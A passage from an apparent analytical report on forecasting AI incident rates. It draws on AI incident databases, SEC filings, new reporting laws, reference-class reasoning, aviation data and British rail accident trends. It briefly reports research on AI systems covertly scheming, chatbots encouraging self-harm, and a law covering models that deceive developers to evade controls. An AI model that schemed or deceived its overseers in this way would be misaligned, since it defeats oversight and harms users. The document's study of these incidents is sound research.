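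Some kinds of harm rarely make the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children from the three databases, points out that a growing emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report, as a suicide or a lawsuit does. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which is about AI systems that covertly pursue aims their users or developers did not intend, argues that journalists favour novel or emotive stories with measurable harm and are likely to pass over technical incidents in which nobody died. It proposes searching openly available sources directly for such incidents, partly because reports can take months to reach a database. Their absence from the records is a serious gap for forecasts of severe AI accidents, because they may be the closest thing AI has to near misses.

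Entries also vary widely in how many cases they represent. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm in a US user, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which a language model estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 were about individuals, three reported safety tests, and three were composites, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold. Neither figure is a credible estimate of how much the harm grew, since a single company statement may account for most of the difference between them.

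### A test against California's collision reports

California's collision reports allow a rare check of AIID's news-based record of autonomous vehicle incidents. Companies testing autonomous vehicles must file these reports with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared the 793 reports with AIID's entries on autonomous vehicles, month by month. They say the two records overlap for 85 months, but their dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

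AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV received as many as 22 reports. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, so AIID's count accounts for about 1.5% of the monthly variation in collisions. Shifting AIID by two months, to allow for slow coverage, raised the correlation only to 0.199, and no shift of up to six months produced a statistically significant result.

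Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level of incidents and their recent trend. They did this separately for each record. The two records put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, while chance alone would give 9.7%. Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the records achieved:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

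The AIID and DMV records show almost no agreement. AIID listed no incident in 54% of the months, although the DMV received at least one collision report every month.

AIID's incident count and the DMV's collision count can even move in opposite directions, as they did after Cruise suspended its operations. In October 2023 one of the company's driverless taxis struck a pedestrian and dragged her about six metres. After the suspension, Cruise's collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to nearly none, the largest drop in collisions in the DMV's record. AIID's count rose slightly over the following six months because press coverage surged, though the rise was not statistically significant.

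The test is somewhat unfair to AIID. Its series includes incidents outside California and some with Teslas under human supervision, which we would not expect the DMV's record to match. Small counts also weaken any correlation. Suppose that journalists covered one collision in twelve, picked at random, and that collisions averaged ten a month with a standard deviation of five (round figures chosen to resemble California's). The correlation would be only about 0.4. The observed 0.123 is well below that, but part of its shortfall from 1 comes from small counts rather than journalists' choices.

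Abraham and colleagues then used the autonomous mileage that the companies also report, which was available for December 2020 to November 2024. Over that period AIID had 39 incidents and the companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was flat, changing by −0.007 incidents a month. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the four years. That would be a large improvement if it were real, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a trend at least this steep more than a quarter of the time.

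Abraham and colleagues suggest that more driving, rather than more danger per mile, explains the incidents. This is plausible, but 39 incidents are too few to rule out a constant rate. The rate also should not be used as a crash rate for driverless cars, because the incidents come from several states and the miles from only one.

Autonomous vehicles are probably an easy case for a news-based database, because a few known companies run them, collisions leave physical evidence, and reporters are interested. If AIID cannot track collisions even here, trends in its counts of scams or harmful chatbot advice deserve even less trust. The database can still show that a kind of incident has happened and how, and it sets a minimum for the number of cases. Readers who know the industry can learn more from it. Abraham and colleagues used AIID's entries alone to work out when Waymo and Cruise arrived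 in California and when Cruise left, though this is information about exposure, not risk per mile.

Most AI systems have no equivalent of mileage. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used as the denominator the number of stars that programmers had given to eight face-swapping tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest in a tool rather than how many fake videos people make with it. Between February and September 2025, AIID's deepfake incidents averaged 13.2 a month, the most in any period the analysis identified, but the adjusted rate was close to its historical average because the number of stars had also grown. Abraham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the risk had returned to normal or stars had merely grown faster than incidents. In their model, a rise of one standard deviation in search interest in deepfakes went with 88% more recorded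 incidents, but this estimate was also not statistically significant (p = 0.121).

### AI incidents in securities filings

A second test starts from AIID and checks whether its incidents appear in a record that companies must file. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) used a copy of the database made on 27 July 2026, when it held 1,597 records. They took the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 and kept those they could link to a US-listed domestic company as developer or deployer. Most dropped out because the organisation was private, foreign or impossible to identify with confidence, or because the entry named only individuals or generic actors. This left 307 incidents linked to 21 companies, including 238 linked to Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft.

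For each incident, they read the company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over the next 12 months. Four incidents (1.3%) were identifiable in the filings. In three others, the company disclosed a directly related legal consequence without identifying the incident. For the remaining 300 (97.7%), the filings did neither. In 278 of those 300 cases, the filings contained general language about AI risk, but it matched both the technology and the harm in only 84.

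The incidents that companies did disclose tended to involve legal proceedings or large sums, such as Zillow's loss of about $304 million and General Motors' cost of about $478 million from Cruise. The severity of harm made no detectable difference to disclosure. Companies substantively disclosed only two of the 42 incidents with the most severe harm, although seven disclosures in all are too few to establish a pattern. This does not imply that the companies broke the law, which requires them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. An incident can badly hurt someone without affecting the share price of a company as large as Alphabet.

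For 1,901 incidents in their merged record, Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the company's filings mentioned that type of risk at all, either before the incident or in the next filing. For half of the incidents, the filings did not. They mentioned the risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for 2% of incidents that damaged things like the information ecosystem or democratic processes. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

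SEC filings are therefore a poor source for counting AI incidents. The comparison can't be used to estimate what AIID misses, because Chincholikar and Chawla started with AIID's incidents and did not search the filings for others. Their sample would exclude an internal failure that never reached the press, even if the company had disclosed it in a filing.

### What companies must now report

Three recent laws require reporting that does not depend on journalists or investors. Sidhu and colleagues compare the laws' definitions, and Mengesha and colleagues compare their scope.

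| | Article 73 of the EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems | Developers of frontier models |
| What they report | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model | As in California |
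| Near misses | No | Only deception that materially raises catastrophic risk | As in California |
| Exposure | No | No | No |
| Public disclosure of reports | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Start | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | January 2026 | 2027 |

The EU's reporting deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. California allows 15 days, but only 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU dates come from the National Law Review, which reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. A steady series of Article 73 reports is therefore unlikely before 2028. Article 55 separately requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the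 EU's AI Office.

New York's law originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, before legislators replaced it with California's definition. The California definition covers one kind of event even if it harms no one. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke such behaviour does not count.

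Companies do not have to report other near misses, and Sidhu and colleagues find no widely used system for collecting them in AI. The closest equivalent to NASA's scheme may be a site that the non-profit MITRE opened in April 2025, where companies can confidentially report events such as tampering with a model.

None of these reporting duties will produce a base rate by itself. The California and New York laws cover extreme events at a small number of frontier model developers, so most years may bring few or no reports. The developers also do not have to report how much people used their models. Article 73 could generate far more data because high-risk systems include many ordinary products, but the reports go to national authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them.

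The EU's threshold also requires judgement. A death qualifies if the system led to it "directly or indirectly", which raises the same question of causation that makes estimates of deaths from medical error differ. Sidhu and colleagues add that there is no settled way to count a failure that recurs across many deployments. If a faulty update causes a system to give a thousand patients the same bad advice, a regulator could receive one report or a thousand.

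Companies can report only the incidents they notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. To calculate a usable incident rate, an authority would have to audit a sample of systems for unreported incidents and ask companies how much their systems are used each year, as California does for miles driven autonomously.

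## How a reference class is chosen

Because records of AI incidents are so sparse, a forecaster usually has to take a base rate from other cases, and the forecast depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Suppose a hospital is about to introduce a chatbot that advises patients on their medication. Its managers could compare the chatbot with medical devices, nurses' telephone advice lines, pharmacy software or other chatbots. All of these comparisons are reasonable, but each would probably give a different rate of harm.

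### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but a doctor deciding whether to send John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, to Madeira cannot determine from them which one to apply to him.

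The obvious remedy is to look at English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended this approach in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But he also saw that there can be good statistics for each of two classes and too few for their overlap, and the probability for the overlap can't be calculated from the other two. A doctor who also took into account Smith's age, his job, whether he smokes and everything else about him would end up with a class containing only Smith, whose outcome nobody knows yet.

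Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects the other main theories of probability as well as the one that defines it as a frequency. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief still needs to know which evidence should guide the belief. Some versions of these theories escape the problem, but Hájek thinks they do so by giving too little guidance on what to believe. He himself holds that probabilities are conditional from the start. On this view, Smith has one chance of recovery given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis. There is no further fact about his "real" chance, but his doctor still has to decide which of the two to act on.

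*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for forecasters who make many predictions at once, though these tools cannot settle a single case. An insurer with 100,000 drivers can check whether each group of drivers crashed as often as expected and redraw the groups if not. Someone forecasting the first major accident with a new kind of AI cannot check their choice of reference class this way.

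### Narrow and broad classes

Aviation has enough data to show how much the choice matters. Imagine that a company has built an AI autopilot for small air taxis and wants to estimate its rate of fatal accidents. It could start from any of these:

| Class | Year | Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Large commercial jets, worldwide | 2025 | 0.005 |
| US air taxis and charter flights | 2014 | 0.23 |
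| US helicopters, mostly non-commercial | 2024 | 0.34 |
| US helicopters, commercial | 2024 | 0.46 |
| US general aviation (mostly private flying) | 2025 | 0.61 |

The fatal accident rate for private flying is about 120 times the rate for large jets. The jet figure is based on Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which lists three fatal accidents in a year with 78.3 million flight hours. The table also counts the Air India crash at Ahmedabad, which Boeing left out because an international study group had not yet assigned it a category. That crash killed 241 people on board, more than three times the number killed on board in the accidents Boeing counted.

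The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. On-Demand Air Taxi Safety Data* reports eight fatal accidents in 3.4 million hours for air taxis, but these figures are more than a decade old. The FAA gives the general aviation rate for fiscal 2025, and GAJSC (2026), a joint committee of the FAA and the industry, estimates a lower rate of 0.52 for fiscal 2026 up to late August.

Commercial flying is usually safer than private flying, but the helicopter figures from Vertical Aviation International's *The Safety Dividend* show a higher accident rate for commercial flights. One year of data for a fairly small class may not mean much. Still, a forecaster who knew only that the new aircraft was commercial would expect a lower rate than for private flying, but might expect a higher one after learning that it was a helicopter.

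In a few cases, airline records include the data Reichenbach worried would be missing, on the overlap between two classes. According to IATA, turboprops had 3.70 accidents of all kinds per million flights from 2021 to 2025, while IATA's member airlines had 0.80. Turboprops flown by member airlines had 1.16. The turboprop rate would have overestimated the risk of these flights about threefold, and the member airlines' rate was much closer, but nobody could have known this without data on the overlap.

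Narrowing the class further soon leaves too few accidents to estimate a reliable rate. For turboprops flown by airlines in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, IATA gives an accident rate of zero in 2024 and 64.86 per million flights in 2025. The 2025 rate represents about four accidents in 62,000 flights. Neither year's rate is a sensible forecast for the following year.

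A clean record in a small class is just as hard to interpret. The trade publication AIN (2025) counted only 16 accidents over 18 years of US fractional-ownership flying, in which several owners share a business jet. AIN (2026) then reported the first death on record in this class, in the first half of 2026. Until then, a forecaster who relied on this class alone would have put the rate of fatal accidents at zero. Major US airlines also had a fatal accident rate of 0.0 in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*, but on 29 January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

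General aviation had roughly 190 to 240 fatal accidents a year between 2017 and 2024, according to the FAA's *2025 General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet*, so chance has little effect on its rate. But the NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* define it as all civil flying outside the rules for airlines, commuter flights and air taxis. That includes both a weekend pilot in a two-seater and a company's professional crew in a business jet, and the average may not describe either of them well.

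Sometimes the available data leave little choice of reference class. The NTSB's *Safety and Industry Data Improvements for Part 135 Operations* (2024) reviewed 116 fatal accidents among smaller US commercial aircraft from 2010 to 2022. This group includes helicopter ambulances, jet charters and planes carrying mail to remote parts of Alaska. The NTSB could not compare trends in these segments because neither its own accident data nor the FAA's figures for flying activity separated them properly. A forecaster interested in helicopter ambulances may have to use an accident rate that includes jets.

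The trade-off between narrow and broad classes can be written as

expected squared error = (class's true rate − new system's true rate)² + sampling variance.

Suppose a new system will cause 10 incidents per million hours. A narrow class has the same true rate, but its record contains only four incidents, so chance will typically put the estimate wrong by about 5. A broad class has a true rate of 15 and a record of 400 incidents. Chance moves that estimate by only 0.75, but it is still about 5 too high because the class includes more dangerous systems. The two classes are equally good here. With four times as much data, the narrow class's typical error would fall to 2.5, while the broad class's would stay at about 5. (These figures are invented.)

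A forecaster can estimate the sampling variance of a reference class's incident rate from the number of incidents. The error also includes bias, which depends on the new system's true rate. Because that rate is unknown, the forecaster cannot tell from past cases which class has the smaller error. Statisticians can use partial pooling to combine estimates from narrow and broad classes instead of relying on one, but they still have to decide which classes are related.

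A class also needs a starting date. Boeing counts 645 fatal jet accidents in 998 million departures since 1959, or 0.65 per million. For 2025 alone, its figures give a rate of 0.12 once the Air India crash is added. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* gives 0.04 per million flights for the latest generation of aircraft, about a third of the previous generation's rate. Recent data are clearly better for forecasting next year's flights, but the first decade of jets could be a fairer comparison for a new technology such as an AI autopilot, because engineers were then still learning how jets failed.

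### Reference class forecasting

Psychologists came to reference classes by studying why people's predictions go wrong. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that a forecaster should choose a class of similar cases, find the distribution of their outcomes, and then decide where in that distribution the new case belongs. For the last step, the forecaster makes an intuitive estimate and moves it towards the class average, adjusting it more if such estimates have predicted poorly in the past.

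For example, suppose that kitchen renovations take ten weeks on average and an owner expects to finish in four. If the correlation between owners' expectations and actual times is 0.3, the corrected estimate is

10 + 0.3 × (4 − 10) = 8.2 weeks.

With a correlation of zero, the owner should simply forecast ten weeks.

Kahneman called forecasting from similar past cases the *outside view*, and forecasting from the details of the case at hand the *inside view*. In 1993, he and Dan Lovallo illustrated the difference with a team Kahneman had belonged to, which was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to need between 18 and 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, was then asked to recall similar teams, and said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight years. Kahneman and Lovallo wrote that, if people apply both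 methods equally well, "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) quotes this passage in defence of using reference classes for AI.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, turned the idea into a budgeting procedure for the UK Department for Transport in 2004. His team collected the cost overruns of past projects and sorted them into roads, railways, and bridges and tunnels. Half of the rail projects had gone over budget by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. Planners estimated that a second tram line in Edinburgh would cost £255 million before contingencies, and its promoters allowed £320 million. Using the rail figures, reviewers could add 40% to the estimate to get a budget with an even chance of being enough (£357 million), or 57% for an 80% chance (£400 million).

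The Edinburgh tram shows how hard it is to check such forecasts. The city merged the line with another and built only part of the combined route, for more than £770 million, so nobody can compare the forecast directly with the outcome. The 80% figure also depended on the worst fifth of just 46 rail projects, or about nine. If a later project stays within a larger budget, the forecast may have been accurate, or the builders may have spent what they were given.

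Better evidence comes from comparing methods on the same projects. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) did this for 56 completed projects, mostly in construction, and found that reference class forecasting predicted cost and duration better than the standard methods they tested. It worked best when the past projects closely resembled the new one. In a forecasting tournament on world politics, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that a training course of about an hour improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. The course taught other techniques besides looking for comparison classes, so only part of the gain may be due to base rates.

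Forecasters have good reason to start from a reference class when many similar cases have already ended. This is true of rail projects, but much less clearly true of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI.

### Reference classes for an AI catastrophe

Freitas-Groff tried to find base rates for human extinction caused by superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across the board. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and meant it as a starting point for further adjustment. These are the estimates for a period of fifty years:

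| Reference class | Range of estimates | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0–0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Current AI systems | 0–0.104% | 0.072% | 0.139% |
| Serious defects in products | Near 0–58.5% | 2.29% | 0.065% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0–67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
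| Overall | | 3.75% | 0.032% |

The arithmetic mean for a more capable species is more than 1,000 times the arithmetic mean for known threats. Some rows are much weaker than others. The product class counts events such as car recalls, which are nothing like an extinction. The geometric mean for current AI systems is higher than the highest estimate in its row, so at least one of the two must be wrong. Freitas-Groff describes the method behind that row as tenuous.

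The same fossil evidence can support very different extinction rates, depending on which species count as intelligent. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant case, the rate is 50%. But other great apes are intelligent too and, as far as Freitas-Groff knows, have caused no extinctions. Counting all eight great ape species lowers the rate to 6.25%, and counting all 450 primate species lowers it to 0.11%.

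For inventions, the difficulty is that nobody has ever observed a human extinction. Freitas-Groff starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which in effect adds one imaginary invention that half caused extinction. After n real inventions and no extinctions, the estimated rate is

0.5 / (n + 1).

With seven inventions the estimate is about 6%, and with 81 it is about 0.6%, close to the two ends of the range in the table. The estimate depends on the prior and on how many past inventions someone considers threatening. Listing nuclear weapons and nuclear power separately would lower it without any change in the evidence.

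The method of averaging matters as much as the choice of class. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but their geometric mean is 0.1%. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest estimates, while very small ones sharply lower the geometric mean. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest estimate. Across all the classes, the arithmetic mean is more than 100 times the geometric mean.

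If the weights express how likely each reference class is to be the right one, probability theory requires a forecaster to combine the estimates using the arithmetic mean. For example, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the 10% estimate applies cannot consistently put the overall risk below 5%. The geometric mean makes more sense if all the estimates are noisy measurements of the same quantity. Here the main uncertainty is about which comparison applies, so the arithmetic mean seems the better choice, though the result is only as reliable as the weights, which Freitas-Groff set partly by intuition.

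The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt used a much broader class of all wars, famines, epidemics and other events that killed a large share of the world's population. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of people within a decade, which implies a yearly chance of about 2%. The frequency of these disasters was roughly inversely proportional to their size, so an event that kills 10% of people should have a yearly chance of about 0.2%, or 5% over 25 years.

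This class has more events than any class of AI disasters could have, but none of them was an accident with a technology. Steinhardt uses the 5% as a base rate, not as a forecast for AI. Steinhardt finds that many of the worst events involved something that could copy itself, like a virus, or groups that could coordinate, like an army. AI could do both, so Steinhardt adds 10 percentage points. This adjustment is twice the base rate, and most of the disagreement about AI is over how large it should be.

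Steinhardt also asks whether calendar years are the right unit of exposure. The world economy has doubled about as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous nineteen centuries. If risk grows with economic change, a decade now involves far more exposure than a decade in 1600. Steinhardt sees little sign of this in the data, but the older records are patchy.

### The dispute over the outside view

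Critics object that people can choose whichever class supports what they already believe. The economist Robin Hanson has compared advanced AI with the farming and industrial revolutions, which greatly sped up growth but took many years to spread. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to be extremely dangerous, has compared it with the appearance of human intelligence. Each can call his comparison an outside view. Critics call this "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's class with another class, and they end up arguing about the same details as before.

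Yudkowsky also complained, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, that people use the phrase "outside view" to end arguments. If someone points out an important way in which AI differs from past cases, an opponent can dismiss the point as the kind of inside-view reasoning that misleads people. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), added that people now apply the term to many things besides reference class forecasting, including loose analogies and deference to experts. Evidence that base rates improve railway budgets does not show that an analogy with the industrial revolution improves AI forecasts.

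Freitas-Groff replies that a reference class should only start the discussion. Some classes are clearly more plausible than others, and the spread of estimates across them is informative. Comparing classes also shows what a person has to believe to reach a high or low estimate. In Freitas-Groff's results, the more weight someone gives to what humans did to other animals, the more worried about AI they should be. The reply seems right, and comparing classes makes the disagreement easier to examine, but the spread still depends on who chose the classes. Adding another class with a rate near zero would widen the range and lower the average.

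Forecasters can limit this freedom by writing down which classes they will use, and why, before they look up the rates. For the air taxi autopilot, the company might decide in advance to consider only aircraft with fewer than ten seats that carry paying passengers. That would exclude the large jets, which have a very low accident rate, before the company saw how including them would change the forecast. A class chosen in advance can still be a bad one, so the company should also report the results for a few alternatives.

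Reporting the range of rates across classes can make it unnecessary to choose one. Suppose a regulator will demand extra tests for any autopilot with an expected rate above 0.001 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours. Every class in the aviation table is above that limit, so the regulator can demand the tests without deciding which class is right. If the limit were 0.1, large jets would fall below it and the other classes above it, so the regulator would have to decide whether the autopilot is more like an airliner or a small charter plane.

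## Estimating how often accidents happen

Dividing a reference class's accidents by its exposure gives a base rate, but an unreliable one for serious accidents, which are rare and in many industries have become rarer. In those industries, an average over the last fifty years overstates today's risk, but an average over the last five may be based on one accident or none.

*Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) lists every fatal collision, derailment and overrun from 1967 to 2019 (in an overrun, a train fails to stop before the buffers at the end of a line). These 81 accidents killed 321 people. The list leaves out most deaths on the railway, such as those of trespassers and of pedestrians on level crossings.

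### Fitting a falling rate

Evans assumes that the number of accidents in each period follows a Poisson distribution whose mean changes over time:

expected accidents = α × k × exp(βt).

Here k is the number of train-kilometres in the period, t is the time in years, α sets the overall level of risk and β is the yearly change in the accident rate. Because k is a multiplier, the predicted number of accidents rises when more trains run, even if each journey is just as safe. The analyst chooses the α and β that make the recorded counts most probable.

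For British trains, the estimate of β is −7.4% a year with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so the accident rate halves about every nine years. The last column below applies this trend to the train-kilometres in each period.

| Period | Train-km (billions) | Fatal accidents | Accidents expected from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1976 | 4.43 | 39 | 44 |
| 1977–1986 | 4.12 | 21 | 20 |
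| 1987–1996 | 4.28 | 16 | 10 |
| 1997–2006 | 5.08 | 4 | 5 |
| 2007–2019 | 7.40 | 1 | 3 |

Evans checks the fit with a statistic called the scaled deviance. If a model is right, its deviance should be close to its degrees of freedom, here the number of periods minus the number of quantities estimated. He uses eleven shorter periods. The falling trend has a deviance of 10.8 with nine degrees of freedom, while a constant rate has a deviance of 96.0 with ten, so the constant rate clearly does not fit.

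For 2019, the trend gives 0.289 accidents per billion train-kilometres. Trains ran 0.603 billion kilometres that year, so the expected number of accidents was

0.289 × 0.603 = 0.174,

or about one every six years. The chance of at least one in a year is 1 − exp(−0.174), or 16%.

Simple averages would have given very different estimates from the fitted trend. The average rate over all 53 years implies 1.9 accidents a year at 2019 traffic levels, eleven times the trend's estimate. The average since 2007 implies 0.08 a year, but it depends on a single accident, the 2007 derailment at Grayrigg, and a second accident would have doubled it. Fitting a trend lets accidents from the 1970s inform the current rate, assuming that safety has improved by a similar percentage every year.

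Even so, the trend line is very uncertain in its last years, when hardly any of the 81 accidents happened. The 95% interval for 2019 is roughly 0.08 to 0.37 accidents a year, which means the chance of at least one accident that year was between 8% and 31%. The true uncertainty is larger because the interval assumes that the shape of the trend is right. For example, the trend implies about three accidents from 2008 to 2019, but none happened. If the trend were right, the chance of that would be only about 5%, so safety may have been improving faster than the trend by then.

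Each year without an accident also lowers the estimate. PACTS, a British transport safety charity, reports Evans's earlier estimates of 0.31 accidents a year for 2013 and 0.26 for 2015. He estimated 0.20 for 2017 and 0.17 for 2019.

A smooth trend fits sudden changes poorly. In the early 2000s, Britain introduced the Train Protection and Warning System, which automatically brakes trains that pass certain red signals. When Evans allowed for it, his estimate of yearly deaths for 2003 fell from 4.1 to 2.5. He could make that adjustment because he knew which past accidents the system might have prevented. An AI developer who replaces a model often has no comparable way to adjust the old model's failure rate.

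### From accidents to deaths

The last two columns divide the 0.174 accidents expected in 2019 among levels of severity, measured by the number of people killed, in the same proportions as the 81 past accidents.

| Deaths in the accident | Accidents, 1967–2019 | Total deaths | Expected accidents a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 37 | 0.079 | 0.08 |
| 2–3 | 21 | 46 | 0.045 | 0.10 |
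| 4–9 | 18 | 100 | 0.039 | 0.21 |
| 10 or more | 5 | 138 | 0.011 | 0.30 |
| All | 81 | 321 | 0.174 | 0.69 |

The mean is 3.96 deaths per accident, and 0.174 × 3.96 gives 0.69 deaths a year. Five of the 81 accidents killed ten or more people, so the yearly chance of another accident that bad is about 0.174 × 5/81, or 1.1%. Those five caused 43% of all the deaths, which suggests a heavy tail.

This calculation assumes that accidents have become rarer but not milder. Evans tested this by plotting deaths per accident over time. The fitted line rises slightly, but the slope is not statistically significant, so he treats the mean as constant. A few disasters can still change that mean. In 1999, shortly before the journal article introducing his method was due to appear, a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people. According to the abstract of *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline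 railways*, that one accident raised his estimates of current and future deaths.

Evans separately analyses the 196 fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles, which happened mostly at level crossings and killed an average of only 1.39 people. They have declined more slowly, by 3.8% a year, and he expected 1.60 in 2019. Two of the 196 killed at least ten people, which implies a yearly chance of about 1.6% for a collision that deadly. This is higher than the 1.1% for collisions, derailments and overruns, but two accidents are very few to base a comparison on.

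One of the two happened at Great Heck in 2001, when a car ran off a motorway onto the line, a passenger train hit it, and a freight train then hit the passenger train. Ten people died. Evans groups it with accidents involving road vehicles, while the rail industry's risk model groups such accidents with derailments. Moving Great Heck to the derailments' group would raise the number of train accidents with ten or more deaths from five to six.

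### The forecast and later accidents

At least three fatal accidents of the kind Evans counts have happened since 2019. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from Britain's rail accident investigators, describes two of them. In August 2020, a train derailed at Carmont in Scotland, killing three people, after heavy rain washed stones from a badly built drain onto the track. In October 2024, two trains collided head-on at Talerddig in Wales, killing one passenger. The rails were slippery, a system for putting sand on them did not work, and one train failed to stop where it should have waited for the other.

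The third was a collision at Elstow, near Bedford, on 19 June 2026. The rail regulator, ORR (2026), confirms that it killed the driver of one of the trains. White reports in *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire* that the train had passed a red signal and hit another that had stopped unexpectedly. More than 160 of the estimated 257 people on board were hurt.

If traffic had stayed at its 2019 level and the rate had kept falling by 7.4% a year, the expected number of accidents from 2020 to early December 2026 would have been 0.9. The chance of three or more would have been about 6%, or about 9% after allowing for uncertainty in the estimated trend. The three accidents that occurred therefore suggest that the forecast was somewhat too low, but they don't refute it. Adding them to the data, with the same assumption about traffic, slows the estimated decline to about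 6.7% a year and raises the expected number for 2026 from 0.10 to 0.14.

The forecast of deaths was more accurate. The same calculation gives 3.6 deaths over the period, and the three accidents killed five people. There were more accidents than expected, but each killed fewer people, so the two errors partly cancelled. A slightly different collision on a train carrying hundreds of people could have killed many more, and the forecast would then have been far too low.

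A forecast of fatal accidents also leaves out serious accidents in which nobody dies. In August 2026, a train derailed in East Sussex and three carriages overturned onto their sides. LBC's *Rail investigators uncover 'track irregularity' in Sussex derailment* reports 30 injuries and no deaths. Evans's list would not include this accident, but it would include Elstow, where one person died.

RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, continued to predict deaths from train accidents despite the clean record from 2008 to 2019. Its Safety Risk Model estimates the frequency and consequences of about 130 kinds of accidental event. For collisions, derailments and overruns, the model has consistently predicted more deaths than Evans, with an estimate for 2016 of 2.3 a year against his 0.9. For collisions with road vehicles, which happen often enough to leave a better record, the estimates were much closer,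 at 2.0 from the model and 2.5 from Evans.

*Review of LU and RSSB Safety Risk Models* (Taig and Hunt, 2012) describes how the model works. Analysts define an event, such as a passenger train derailing, and use past data and fault trees to estimate how often it happens at different speeds. They then trace the possible outcomes with an event tree, whose branches depend on factors such as how far the train moves from the centre of the track and what it hits. The model can therefore include disasters that have never happened in Britain. For instance, when a bus hit a train on a level crossing in Hungary, analysts added that kind of collision and estimated how often it would happen in Britain.

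Because the model includes such disasters, Taig and Hunt expected its estimate to exceed the recorded deaths in most five-year periods and fall well below them in the few with a serious accident. They also thought that analysts tended to make cautious estimates when they were very uncertain about rare, severe events. A similar model for London Underground predicted 5.7 deaths a year when the average over five years had been 0.8. Taig and Hunt attributed part of that gap to old estimates that nobody had updated as the Underground became safer.

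The first explanation accounts for less of the difference from Evans's forecast than from a five-year average, because his severity data cover half a century and include several disasters. Caution probably accounts for a good part of the difference. The five deaths since 2019 are also closer to his forecast than to the roughly 16 implied by 2.3 a year, but this is weak evidence, since much of the model's total comes from accidents that, by its own estimates, would not happen in most seven-year periods. According to its *Latest Updates in Risk and Safety Intelligence*, RSSB has since rebuilt the model, so the comparison may not hold for the current version.

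### Partial pooling

Until 2008, Evans divided the accidents in his list into four types and estimated a separate trend for each. He now fits one trend to all of them. The Elstow collision shows the danger of dividing a small record too finely. In his list, the last fatal accident in which a train passed a red signal and hit the train ahead happened at Eccles in 1984. A forecaster who analysed this type alone before Elstow would have seen no fatal accidents for more than three decades and might have put the risk close to zero.

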